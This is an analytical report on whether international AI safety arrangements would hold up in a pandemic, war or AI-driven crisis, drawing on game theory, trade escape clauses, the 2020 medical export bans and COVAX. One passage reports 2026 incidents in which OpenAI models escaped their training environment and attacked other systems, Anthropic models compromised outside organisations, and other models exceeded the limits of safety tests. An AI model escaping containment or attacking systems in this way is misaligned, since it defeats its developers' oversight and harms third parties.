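# Will international AI safety arrangements survive a global emergency?

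## What the arrangements are and what a crisis does to an agreement

An AI safety arrangement is an agreement, network or channel between states, legally binding or not, that is meant to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and the main arrangements all date from that month or later, except for the controls on chip exports that the United States imposed on China from 2022.

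A global emergency is an acute, fast-moving threat to many states at once, such as a pandemic or a war, that governments respond to under exceptional powers or pressure. Past emergencies broke some kinds of international cooperation and left others working. Political scientists and economists explain this with a fairly simple model, which they developed mainly for trade agreements. Much of it carries over to AI.

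### The arrangements in December 2026

The main forum for joint technical work is a network of AI security institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models. UK AISI (2026), the British institute, lists ten members, who met in Seoul in 2026 alongside a machine-learning conference. The network dates from November 2024. In December 2025 it changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It mostly produces guidance, such as the list of agreed practices and open questions on automated testing that NIST, the US standards agency, announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes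 Consensus Areas*.

Two other efforts deal with the science rather than with testing. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on advanced AI. Thirty countries and three international organisations nominate members to its advisory panel, according to the UK government's July 2025 notice, *International AI Safety Report*. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

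At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and to set up an incident channel through which one government warns the other of a serious AI event (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026). These are understandings, as the summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). At a further summit in Shenzhen on November 19, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

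Export controls are national rules that ban sales of certain goods, software or knowledge to foreigners, or require a licence for them. The US controls on AI chips are the main existing tool of compute governance, the attempt to control or monitor AI development through the chips and data centres it needs. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200.

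| Arrangement | Members | Legal force | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI security institutes | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | Voluntary | Work together on methods for testing advanced AI |
| US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | US, China | Political understanding, no formal agreement | Exchange views on risks and benefits; set up a line for AI incidents |
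| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts on the panel; the Dialogue is open to all UN members | General Assembly resolution, not binding | Experts assess the evidence; governments attend and discuss |
| International AI Safety Report | Nominees of 30 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU | Advisory | Advise the chair on content; promote the findings at home |
| US export controls on AI chips | US, with some allied controls; China is the target, not a party | Binding national law | Sellers need a licence, or may not sell at all |

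Only the chip controls have the force of law. They are not an agreement with China, so Washington can tighten or loosen them alone, and it tightened them on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit. The other four arrangements depend on members continuing to want them. The two leading AI powers are unlikely to make a binding agreement soon. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University, who said before the September summit that a formal agreement "may be near impossible". Sacks added that it would be enough for the two leaders to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

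### Three kinds of emergency

An emergency unrelated to AI, such as a pandemic or a war, takes up ministers' time, stops scientists and inspectors from travelling, and may set members of the same arrangement against each other. Governments then neglect AI cooperation or use it as leverage in a dispute about something else. Such leverage is a real danger for the US-China channel, because the two governments negotiate over AI as one item among many. The Chinese ministry's list of eight results from September puts AI seventh, between drug enforcement and the lease of two pandas to the Atlanta zoo. The Shenzhen talks also covered tariffs, farm purchases and oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. A quarrel over any of these could halt the AI dialogue even if neither side had broken a promise about AI.

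Other emergencies begin with an AI system. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists several small examples from the summer of 2026. In July, a large group of OpenAI models escaped from the closed system in which the company was training them, then attacked the computers of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic later found that its own models had compromised three other organisations in the same month. Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the intended limits of safety tests. None of these events grew into a global emergency, but incident channels are meant for larger events of the same type. Getting information in such a case is difficult because the government of the country where the model was built will probably learn of the problem first and has reasons to stay silent. A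 warning invites blame and may reveal a capability or a weakness that the government would prefer to hide.

In an emergency, AI may also be a scarce resource needed for the response. Suppose that only the most capable models can find and repair software flaws as fast as an attacker exploits them, or design a treatment for a new disease within days. Computing power that one country uses to run those models would then be unavailable to others, just as a dose of vaccine can be given only once. A warning is different, because the sender still has the information after sharing it. A government would therefore be tempted to reserve its chips and best models for its own hospitals, banks and armed forces. US officials already describe AI partly in these terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous"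 Chinese models in use for cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported.

A real crisis could combine all of these. A wave of AI-driven cyberattacks during a war would distract governments, give the country of origin something to hide, and make defensive AI scarce.

### What counts as survival

An arrangement can survive in one sense and fail in another. In the weakest sense, it survives if its body still exists, with a name, members and a next meeting. International bodies often survive in this sense even when they achieve little, because keeping one going is easier than explaining why it closed. The testing network has done so too so far, although its name and purpose changed in 2025 and the word "safety" disappeared from its title. Its resources may be less secure. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS),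 suggested that members jointly pay for a secretariat to give the work more continuity.

In a stricter sense, an arrangement survives if its members still do what they promised. This test is useful only if the promise is definite, because a duty to "exchange views" is very hard to break. The incident channel could contain a more demanding duty, since EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes a plan for it to cover serious incidents involving each country's own models. But by mid-November neither government had publicly said who would staff the line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without a threshold for reporting, an outsider could not tell whether a government that reported nothing had broken its promise.

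In the strictest sense, an arrangement survives if it still does its job. Two governments might keep a line open, answer every test call and break no rule, while a warning about a real attack is delayed for two days because the official who has it lacks the authority to send it. Another state might suspend one duty for a month, openly and with an explanation, while everything else continues to work. The second case looks worse on a strict count of compliance, but it does far less harm.

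### Why states keep promises that nobody enforces

No court or police force enforces the voluntary arrangements. One explanation of why states keep such promises anyway is that they expect to deal with each other again. This explanation comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide.

An agreement between two states to share the results of dangerous-capability tests on their AI models can be treated as a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each state either keeps the promise or cheats. If both keep it, each receives a payoff R. If only one cheats, it receives T and the other receives the worst payoff of all. If both cheat, each receives P. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. In a single round, cheating therefore gives a state a higher payoff whatever the other does.

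Repetition can change the answer. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a state puts on the future. With d = 0.6, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.6 today, a payoff of 1 in the round after that is worth 0.36, and so on. Patient governments have a high d, and so do governments that are confident that the relationship will last. Suppose also that once one side cheats, the other never cooperates again. A state that always keeps its word then receives R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats receives T once and P in every later round, worth T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when

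d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from cheating. The bottom is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round once cooperation has ended. The threshold therefore rises when the gain from cheating is larger and falls when the loss in later rounds is larger.

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A crisis might raise T to 9 for one round, perhaps because the test results reveal a flaw that a state could exploit in a war, or because the shared resource is suddenly scarce. The threshold for that round is then 6/8, or 0.75. Two states with d = 0.6 will cooperate in calm times and cheat in the crisis, even though neither has become less patient or less honest. Years of good behaviour are therefore weak evidence of how states will behave in an emergency, since they show only that d is above the calm threshold.

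Different emergencies affect these quantities differently. When AI is the scarce means of response, T rises because a state gains more by hoarding it. A war or pandemic can also raise T, and it can lower d because a government that fears for its survival gives less weight to later rounds. An AI accident that only one government knows about violates the model's assumption that each side sees when the other cheats. Verification, the means by which parties check that others are keeping an agreement, therefore matters as much as the payoffs.

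People disagree about whether AI competition has payoffs of this shape. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. President Trump takes the opposite view, writing that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If one country could win permanently, the other would have no later rounds in which to punish it, and the argument from repetition would fail. The prospects for restraint therefore depend heavily on whether leaders believe a permanent win is possible.

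### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets a party suspend a duty for a time, on stated conditions, without leaving the agreement. The standard theory comes from *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001), which starts from the same repeated game. (Its D, P and N are T, R and P here.) In the model, each government faces unpredictable political pressure to protect its industries, and in some rounds the pressure is too strong to resist. Without an escape clause, the government then cheats and cooperation collapses. The clause lets it break the rule openly, accept a penalty and return to cooperation in the next round. Its partners do not retaliate, because they may need the clause themselves later.

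Suppose the agreement between the two states with d = 0.6 contains a clause that lowers its user's payoff by 2.5. The table gives the total value of each choice, counting all later rounds.

| Choice | Calm round (T = 5) | Crisis round (T = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the promise | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Cheat | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| Use the clause at a cost of 2.5 | 7.0 | 11.0 |

In calm times, a state gets 3 for keeping its word and only 2.5 (5 − 2.5) for using the clause, so it keeps its word. In the crisis, using the clause is better than either keeping its word or cheating. The state gives up 2.5 now but keeps the benefits of later cooperation, so the agreement survives.

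In the example, the cost of using the clause has to be between 2 and 3, which is a fairly narrow range. If it were below 2, both states would use the clause in calm times too, and the agreement would achieve little. If it were above 3, a state would do better by cheating in the crisis. The upper limit is the present value of everything a state would lose through a permanent breakdown, d(R − P)/(1 − d), which is 1.5 × 2 = 3 here.

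Trade history fits this pattern reasonably well. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, let a country raise barriers when imports seriously injured an industry, but the country had to compensate the exporters or face retaliation. Governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They relied much more on antidumping duties, which were easier to use and targeted imports sold below fair value, imposing them more than 2,000 times after 1970. Negotiators later tried to draw governments back to the proper clause with a World Trade Organization rule that bars exporters from retaliating during the first three years. The European Exchange Rate Mechanism, a system of linked currencies, is an example of the opposite mistake. It became steadily less tolerant of adjustments, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992. Rosendorff and Milner present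 these cases as consistent with their theory and leave systematic tests to later research.

A state that uses an escape clause pays without being forced to, because paying shows that it intends to return to the agreement. An international body is still useful for checking that the state has paid and telling the others. It is harder to judge whether the emergency is genuine. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies agreements in which each government alone knows how much political pressure it faces, so its partners cannot simply believe a claim of hardship. Requiring payment helps here too, since a government under little pressure will not want to pay.

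### Where the example is too simple

The example assumes an unexpected crisis that never recurs. Real governments know that more crises will come, and that they will sometimes suffer when a partner uses the clause. This lowers the value of future cooperation, and so lowers the highest penalty for using the clause that will work. Rosendorff and Milner allow for a new shock in every round and still find that some agreement with a clause is at least as good for both sides as one without. They also find that if the penalty is too high for anyone to use the clause, a big enough shock will almost certainly end the agreement eventually.

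The example also assumes that the other side keeps cooperating while one state uses the clause. This is the least realistic assumption for a global emergency, because the same shock hits everybody. If both states suspend their duties in the same round, neither collects the 9. Each receives the breakdown payoff minus the cost, or 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, which is worse than an ordinary round of breakdown. Using the clause is still slightly better than cheating on a partner who is using it (3.0 against 2.5), because cooperation resumes afterwards. Rosendorff and Milner assume that shocks in the two countries are independent, and say in a footnote that linked shocks would not alter their central result. That may be true of whether the agreement lasts, but if its whole purpose was to provide help during the emergency, it would not do so while both states had suspended their duties.

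Finally, cheating in the example ends cooperation forever, but states are usually more forgiving. George Downs and David Rocke, whose work Rosendorff and Milner discuss, showed that shorter punishments can also sustain cooperation. In the example, three rounds of breakdown are enough to prevent cheating in calm times. But a shorter punishment deters cheating less, so the highest workable cost of the clause falls from 3 to about 2.35. If the clause costs 2.5, a state in crisis would then do better to cheat and wait for its partner to forgive it. A loss of patience has a similar effect. If the crisis permanently lowers d from 0.6 to 0.5, the limit falls to 2, and no cost is both high enough to discourage use of the clause in calm times and low enough to make using it better than cheating in the crisis.

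Arms control treaties mostly lack clauses that allow temporary suspension. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, most of the SALT agreements on strategic weapons and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles had none, though some let a party withdraw after giving notice. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that leaders face fewer sudden demands from voters and firms over arms control than over trade. Frontier AI has features of both fields. It matters to armies, but the companies that build it are private and have investors, customers and lobbyists.

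The voluntary AI arrangements do not need an escape clause, because members can just stop taking part. In the model's terms, they already contain one, with almost no penalty for using it. Such an arrangement can easily survive a crisis as an organization, since members can ignore it without breaking it. But with so little penalty for stopping, members have little reason to keep sharing test results or sending warnings once that becomes inconvenient.

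## Export bans on medical supplies in 2020

In early 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic raised demand for masks, gloves, gowns and ventilators in nearly every country within weeks, much faster than factories could expand. These goods are rivalrous, meaning that one country's use leaves less for others. By late April, 80 countries and customs territories had banned or restricted exports because of the pandemic, mostly of medical supplies. World trade law allowed most of these bans. Members of the European Union (EU) even blocked sales to each other, but they reopened most of that trade within about a month.

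### How the bans spread

China was the largest exporter of most protective equipment before the pandemic. After locking down Wuhan on January 23, it bought more equipment abroad and sold less. Bown (2021), in *How COVID-19 medical supply shortages led to extraordinary trade and industrial policy*, found that China exported 12.5% fewer masks and respirators in the first quarter than a year earlier, and 22.1% fewer protective garments. Accounts differ on how much of this was government policy. China reserved the output of its mask factories for itself, according to News Sniffer's *The World Needs Masks. China Makes Them, but Has Been Hoarding Them*, but the Chinese government denied restricting exports. Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, had supplied more than a third of China's exported protective garments and accounted for about three quarters of the decline in garment exports. It had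 supplied only 4% of exported masks, so its lockdown explains little of the decline in mask exports.

From January 24, Taiwan openly banned mask exports without a permit, initially for a month, according to a notice from its Ministry of Health and Welfare, *Banned the export of medical-grade and N95 face masks* (2020).

In Europe, the restrictions came mainly from the countries that made the equipment. On March 3, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France was requisitioning all stocks and production of protective masks. Germany banned exports of masks, gloves and protective suits the next day. The German ban covered exports to other EU members and the rest of the world, with narrow exceptions such as international aid, according to Reed Smith's *The EU's response to COVID-19* (2020). Poland, Bulgaria and the Czech Republic also imposed restrictions, according to Mayer Brown's *EU and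 EU Member States Impose COVID-19-Related Export Restrictions* (2020).

Italy, which then had Europe's worst outbreak, needed these supplies most urgently. According to the Irish Times' *Coronavirus*, French authorities seized an estimated six million masks in Lyon, the entire stock of a warehouse from which the Swedish company Mölnlycke supplied much of southern Europe. Mölnlycke had contracted to deliver a million of them to Italy and another million to Spain. It ordered replacements from Asia, and France confiscated some of those too. France eventually released two million masks for Italy and Spain.

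Italy also restricted exports of medical supplies. Four days after the first case in northern Italy, the head of its civil protection agency banned any exports he had not personally approved. In March, Italian customs police seized about 800,000 masks and gloves on their way to Switzerland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scramble for supplies to fight coronavirus strains global solidarity* (2020). German customs officers had already stopped a truck carrying 240,000 masks to Switzerland, The Local's *Coronavirus* (2020) reported.

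On March 3, India restricted exports of 26 drug ingredients and medicines, including paracetamol. By March 21, it was one of ten governments that had imposed more than one restriction, according to *Tackling COVID-19 Together* (Evenett, 2020).

The United States followed on April 3, when it invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private firms' production, to control exports of respirators, masks and gloves. The manufacturer 3M disclosed that the administration had asked it to stop sending US-made respirators to Canada and Latin America, and warned of "significant humanitarian implications". The administration also instructed 3M to import 166.5 million respirators over three months from its factories in China. The first version of the export rule, on April 10, covered exports to Canada and Mexico, but a revision a week later exempted them.

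Global Trade Alert, a monitoring project at the University of St. Gallen, counted 24 governments restricting exports of medical supplies by March 11 (Evenett, *Tackling Coronavirus*, 2020) and 54 by March 21. *Learning from trade policy responses in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Fiorini and Yildirim, 2020) puts the figure at about 75 by early April. The World Trade Organization (WTO) reported a total of 80 in *Export Prohibitions and Restrictions* (2020), dated April 23. The WTO counted the 27 EU states separately, although they shared a common export control by then. Counting the EU as a single member gives a total of 54.

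### What the law allowed

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) bans most export restrictions other than taxes. But Article XI:2(a) exempts those "temporarily applied to prevent or relieve critical shortages" of food or other essential products. World Trade Organization judges have read "temporarily" to mean for a limited time, to meet a passing need, and a "critical" shortage to mean one of decisive importance. A ban on mask exports in March 2020 could easily meet both conditions. A state whose ban meets them has not broken an obligation, so it does not need an excuse.

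A state that fails those conditions can defend its restrictions under two other articles. Article XX(b) permits measures necessary to protect human life or health. The state has to prove the necessity, and a complainant can argue that a milder restriction would have worked as well. Article XXI lets a state take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". A pandemic by itself probably doesn't qualify, since the phrase refers to relations between states. Governments had little need to argue the point, because most of those that notified the WTO of their restrictions cited Article XI:2, Article XX(b) or both.

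Most bans probably broke no GATT rule, although no WTO panel ruled on them. Governments that imposed them also had few obligations. Article XI:2(a) does not require compensation, unlike Article XIX, the escape clause for import barriers. Governments had to consider importers' needs and give advance notice only when they restricted food exports. A government that banned mask exports had up to six months after the ban took effect to notify the WTO.

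By April 23, 2020, only 13 WTO members had notified the organization of their export restrictions, or 39 with EU states counted individually. WTO staff had to compile their list of restrictions partly from news reports and government websites. Hospitals and suppliers often did not know which countries would let a shipment leave.

The G20, a group of large economies, also left its members plenty of room to restrict exports. On March 26, its leaders promised to keep medical supplies flowing "consistent with the needs of our citizens", a phrase that the Geneva Graduate Institute's *COVID-19 and export bans* criticised as a justification for bans. Four days later, G20 trade ministers agreed that any emergency measures governments deemed necessary should be "targeted, proportionate, transparent, and temporary".

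EU law was stricter. The EU's treaties let members restrict trade with each other to protect public health, but only with good justification. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, considered the German ban incompatible with the single market and threatened Germany with legal proceedings, according to Steptoe's *EU takes measures regarding trade with medical equipment*.

### How one ban led to another

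An export ban reduces supply on the world market and raises the price. Foreign buyers then offer more for goods in the countries that still allow exports. Hospitals in those countries face shortages or higher bills, which gives their governments a reason to impose bans too. Each new ban leaves fewer countries exporting, and the price rises again.

The supply of ventilators is especially vulnerable to export bans because few countries export them. Seven countries supply 70% of world exports, according to WITA's *Viral protectionism in the time of coronavirus*. If one of the seven banned exports, prices could rise by up to 10% in the short run, and by much more if other countries reacted.

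Fear of what other governments will do has a similar effect, because foreign buyers may empty a country's warehouses if it waits to restrict exports. The EU's common export control of March 14 was partly a response to this danger. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/402* (2020), the European Commission noted that some of the EU's traditional suppliers had restricted their own exports. It put the regulation into force on the day of publication to stop speculators from depleting stocks. Importers suffered even though governments were mostly protecting themselves rather than punishing each other.

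The best estimates of how export restrictions affect prices come from food. Many governments restricted food exports when prices rose sharply between 2006 and 2011. *Covid 19 and Food Protectionism* (2020) cites research by Giordani, Rocha and Ruta, who found that uncooperative trade policies alone raised world food prices by 13% on average. Martin and Anderson attributed 45% of the rise in the world price of rice to changes in trade policy. *Impacts of export restrictions on the global personal protective equipment trade network* (2021) used a simulation to show that restrictions by the top 5% of exporters could make shortages of protective equipment spread between countries faster than the disease.

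Actual prices rose far more than these estimates. In April 2020, China's export price for masks and respirators was more than eight times its December level, and the price for sales to the EU had risen to more than 13 times its December level. Export bans probably explain only a small part of this. China exported almost double its usual volume of masks and respirators that month, so the main cause must have been extraordinary demand.

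### How the EU reopened its internal trade

From March 15, companies needed a national government's authorisation to export protective equipment from the EU. In return, the Commission expected members to lift their bans on sales to each other, according to WilmerHale's *EU imposes export restrictions on protective gear for healthcare providers* (2020). This addressed a worry in producing countries such as France, which did not want scarce masks to leave the EU. Without a common export control, masks that France sent to a neighbour could be resold to a higher bidder outside the EU.

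Compliance was uneven. Internal market commissioner Thierry Breton said on March 15 that Berlin and Paris had agreed to allow exports, particularly to Italy, according to Medical Xpress' *EU limits medical equipment exports in virus fight* (2020). Germany lifted its ban within three weeks of imposing it. France said only that it would not prevent supplies to other members "once internal vital needs are met", and Swedish officials were still complaining about the Mölnlycke masks weeks later. Romania stopped a shipment of masks for an Italian company on March 18, according to Romania Insider's *Coronavirus pandemic*. By early April, Breton said that only Poland and Slovakia still had bans, but Mölnlycke's spokeswoman said at about the same time that France had just extended its own.

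The bargain also shifted the export barrier to countries outside the EU. The EU soon exempted Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland, but not Serbia, which is largely surrounded by EU members. Serbia's president was furious and turned to China for help, calling Xi Jinping a "friend and brother".

More supply made it easier to relax controls. China's daily output of masks and respirators rose from 10 million to 116 million over four weeks in February, according to ABS-CBN's *China delays mask and ventilator exports after quality complaints*. Its exports of most protective equipment were back to normal by April, and from April to December it exported 130% more masks and respirators than in the same months of 2019. The EU's control on exports leaving the bloc was set to expire after six weeks. The Commission replaced it with a narrower one for another 30 days, then let that expire in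 late May, saying it had "served its purpose" (WorldECR, *EU ends restrictions on PPE exports*, 2020).

India lifted most of its March restrictions on medicines in early April, while the United States kept extending its controls, with changes to the list of products, until June 2021. China introduced export rules in response to complaints about quality, but these also stopped some factories from filling foreign orders. Wu and Bermingham's *Coronavirus* reports that, from April 1, only companies with a licence to sell medical supplies in China could export them. Emergency restrictions can outlast the emergency. The WTO cites an analysis of 251 restrictions on food exports from 2007 to 2012, which found that 88 were still in place after the shortages had ended.

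On April 15, Singapore and New Zealand agreed to remove tariffs on a list of medical and other essential goods and not to restrict their export. China, the United States and the EU did not join, so the agreement had little effect on the world supply of masks.

### Whether the bans helped the countries that imposed them

The main argument for an export ban is that a government's first duty is to its own people. In March 2020, nurses were treating infectious patients without proper masks, and few ministers could have justified letting local factories ship masks abroad. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen defended the EU's controls on exports leaving the bloc by saying "we need that equipment for our healthcare systems".

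Open markets were not necessarily fair either, because in a severe shortage goods go to whoever can pay most. A French doctor said that American buyers had offered three or four times the price, in cash, for masks that France had ordered from China. The US embassy denied that the federal government was involved. Restraint also achieves little if everybody else is hoarding. Public Citizen's *COVID-19 Trade Myth Debunks* argued that US export reviews did not cause other countries to cut off the United States, because most of them had prioritized domestic needs months earlier.

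Export bans can increase supplies at home for a while. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that bans in past food crises lowered domestic prices and raised availability, but the benefit was usually short-lived because the bans also discouraged domestic production. In the simulation of trade in protective equipment, bans likewise gave self-sufficient countries some benefit but harmed the others.

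The trade data for 2020 do not show clearly what effect the export controls had. Bown found that EU exports of many controlled products fell in March and April but did not surge after the controls ended, which suggests that something else may have kept them low. US exports of respirators and masks to Canada and Mexico were 26% higher from April to December than a year earlier, despite the US controls. The prices of these exports peaked at 120% above the pre-pandemic level, a much smaller rise than for Chinese exports. The controls may have held prices down, but demand and lockdowns were also changing and new factories were opening, and Bown considers it impossible to isolate the effect of policy without better data.

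The order to 3M had somewhat clearer results. 3M has a respirator factory in Shanghai, and Shanghai's shipments to the United States, relative to its shipments elsewhere, grew more than those of the average Chinese province. Its prices also rose less. This fits the order's aim, although 3M might have sent more respirators to the United States without it.

The harm to the countries that imposed bans is easier to see in individual cases. Mölnlycke stopped using France as a base because it no longer considered the country reliable, according to a Swedish source in the Irish Times. Canada subsidised a 3M factory in Canada to depend less on US respirators. France ordered 600 million masks from China, which it could receive only if China did not restrict mask exports as France had restricted Mölnlycke's.

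Export bans posed the greatest risk to countries that made little medical equipment themselves. *Trade and the COVID-19 crisis in developing countries* (Espitia, Rocha and Ruta, 2020) looked at the 20 developing countries with the most cases at the time and found that five suppliers (the EU, the United States, China, Japan and South Korea) provided 80% of their imports of critical medical products. Latin America and the Caribbean got less than 4% of their medical products from within the region, according to the United Nations, and four of the region's five largest suppliers restricted exports.

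## COVID-19 vaccine purchasing and the COVAX pool

The mask shortage of 2020 surprised governments, but they expected a vaccine shortage months before any vaccine existed. In April 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) set up COVAX with Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, and CEPI, which funds vaccine research. COVAX was a scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines jointly and divide them among all countries, and 193 participants signed up. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered slightly under one billion, most of them late in the year. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, which COVAX's rules allowed.

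### How the pool was meant to work

In mid-2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work. *The Tragedy of Vaccine Nationalism* (Bollyky and Bown, 2020) counted 160 candidates, 21 of them in clinical trials, and expected most to fail. A country that wanted early doses had to sign an advance purchase contract, committing to a vaccine before regulators had approved it. If it backed only one or two candidates, it might end up with nothing. COVAX was meant to sign contracts with many manufacturers and share out whatever succeeded, giving each member a small stake in every candidate. Pooling was also meant to stop members from bidding against each other.

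Richer members were "self-financing", meaning they paid part of the cost up front and committed to buy their allotted doses. Donors paid for the doses of 92 poorer economies through a fund called the Advance Market Commitment. COVAX originally planned to send each group about 950 million doses. It would allocate doses in proportion to population until every country could vaccinate 20% of its people, roughly the most vulnerable, before giving any country more.

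COVAX's weak point was that self-financing members could also make their own deals with manufacturers. *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19* (Eccleston-Turner and Upton, 2021) reports that COVAX even encouraged them to treat the pool as insurance. A government that could afford both would naturally buy separately and keep COVAX as a backup, but each separate purchase left fewer doses for COVAX to buy. The Gavi-commissioned *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study* (Cooper, Jain and colleagues, 2023) found that COVAX's designers knew by the summer of 2020 that rich countries would buy separately, but did not foresee how fast or on what scale.

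### How rich countries got the early doses

By August 2020, the US programme Operation Warp Speed had funding deals with at least six developers, while COVAX had a contract with only one manufacturer. The US deals entitled the country to 800 million doses if the vaccines worked, and by March 2021 it had secured at least 1.2 billion. The United Kingdom ordered more than five doses per person. COVAX ended 2020 with two binding contracts, for 200 million doses from the Serum Institute of India and 170 million from AstraZeneca. It added 40 million from Pfizer in January 2021 but had no contract with Moderna or Johnson & Johnson until May.

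Gavi has blamed a lack of cash for COVAX's delay in signing contracts. Donors had pledged $2.4 billion by December 2020 but had paid only $400 million, according to Gavi's *COVAX Resource Mobilisation Update* (2021). Gavi's rules let it sign binding contracts only if it already had the money. Cooper and colleagues doubt that cash was the deciding factor. Some senior insiders told them that no finished deal had waited for cash, although others disagreed, and several large contracts came months after the money had arrived. COVAX's caution, slow negotiations and manufacturers' lack of interest may have mattered as much. By the time COVAX was ready to sign, the leading manufacturers already had more orders than they could fill.

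Manufacturers also had a commercial reason to serve other customers before COVAX. COVAX paid an estimated $6.75 for a Pfizer dose, while rich countries paid $20.85 on average. Many people who dealt with the manufacturers told the evaluators that the companies had moved COVAX behind other buyers, but no company has admitted it. Most of COVAX's contracts had no enforceable delivery dates, and manufacturers kept their order books secret, so COVAX could neither punish a delay nor check who had been served first. *Political Prioritization of Access to Medicines and Right to Health* treats this secrecy as a more pressing problem than the advance contracts.

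### India's export halt

COVAX expected 64% of its doses for the first five months of 2021 to come from the Serum Institute, the world's largest vaccine manufacturer. Gavi, with help from the Gates Foundation, had paid the company $300 million in advance, half the price of 200 million doses at $3 each, so that it could build capacity to supply poorer countries. The doses suited places with little refrigeration.

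There had been warnings that supplies from India might be held back. Bollyky and Bown reported that the company's chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, had said in 2020 that "at least initially" its vaccine would go to India's own people. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, had already had trouble getting protective equipment out of India. Cooper and colleagues still judge that relying on the company was a reasonable risk, because it is not clear that anyone else was willing and able to supply as much in early 2021.

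That spring, a deadly second wave of COVID-19 hit India and the government halted vaccine exports. (Gavi dates the halt to March, and the evaluators date it to April.) India had exported 66 million doses by April 28 through COVAX, commercial sales and its own Vaccine Maitri programme, according to *Addressing Different Needs*. COVAX signed contracts with six more manufacturers between May and July, but some of their vaccines lacked WHO approval and others arrived slowly. The Serum Institute's expanded factories supplied India, which administered more than 1.5 billion doses of the institute's vaccines. So Gavi's money helped protect a large and mostly poor population, while African countries that had relied on COVAX waited for doses.

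AFP's *Covax* (2021) reported in January that the WHO hoped to distribute 145 million doses by the end of March. In June, Gavi (2021) announced deals for 2.155 billion doses in 2021, more than the target, but deliveries were much lower.

| Date | Planned | Delivered by COVAX |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2021 | 145 million by the end of March | 38 million |
| September 2021 | No comparable figure | 261 million |
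| End of 2021 | 2 billion | 957 million |
| End of 2023 | No comparable figure | Almost 2 billion |

In mid-January 2021, the WHO's director-general said that countries had administered 39 million doses, only 25 of them in a lower-income country. By September, according to Gavi, rich countries had given 120 doses per 100 people and low-income countries had given three. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) reports that 68.8% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated by December 8, 2021, compared with 3.6% in low-income countries.

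COVAX's allocation rule made the inequality slightly worse. Until September 2021, it did not account for doses that countries had obtained elsewhere. The UK was due 270,000 doses from COVAX between April and June, though 60% of its people had had a first dose by then. The rule also did not account for the severity of each country's outbreak. *Expert Views on COVAX and Equitable Global Access to COVID-19 Vaccines* notes that the first shipment went to Ghana, which had recorded 86,000 cases, while Peru, with a similar population, had recorded 1.4 million.

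In 2022, COVAX had more vaccine than it could use, and supply stopped being the main problem. But only 36% of people in low-income countries had received a first dose by the end of 2023, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025). Public demand had been strongest in 2021 and faded before most of the doses arrived. Many countries also lacked cold storage and health workers.

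### Export controls in the EU and the United States

In January 2021, AstraZeneca told the EU that it would deliver far fewer doses that quarter than planned. On January 29, the European Commission responded by requiring manufacturers with EU contracts to get authorisation before exporting vaccines. The rule exempted deliveries to COVAX and exports to most poorer countries.

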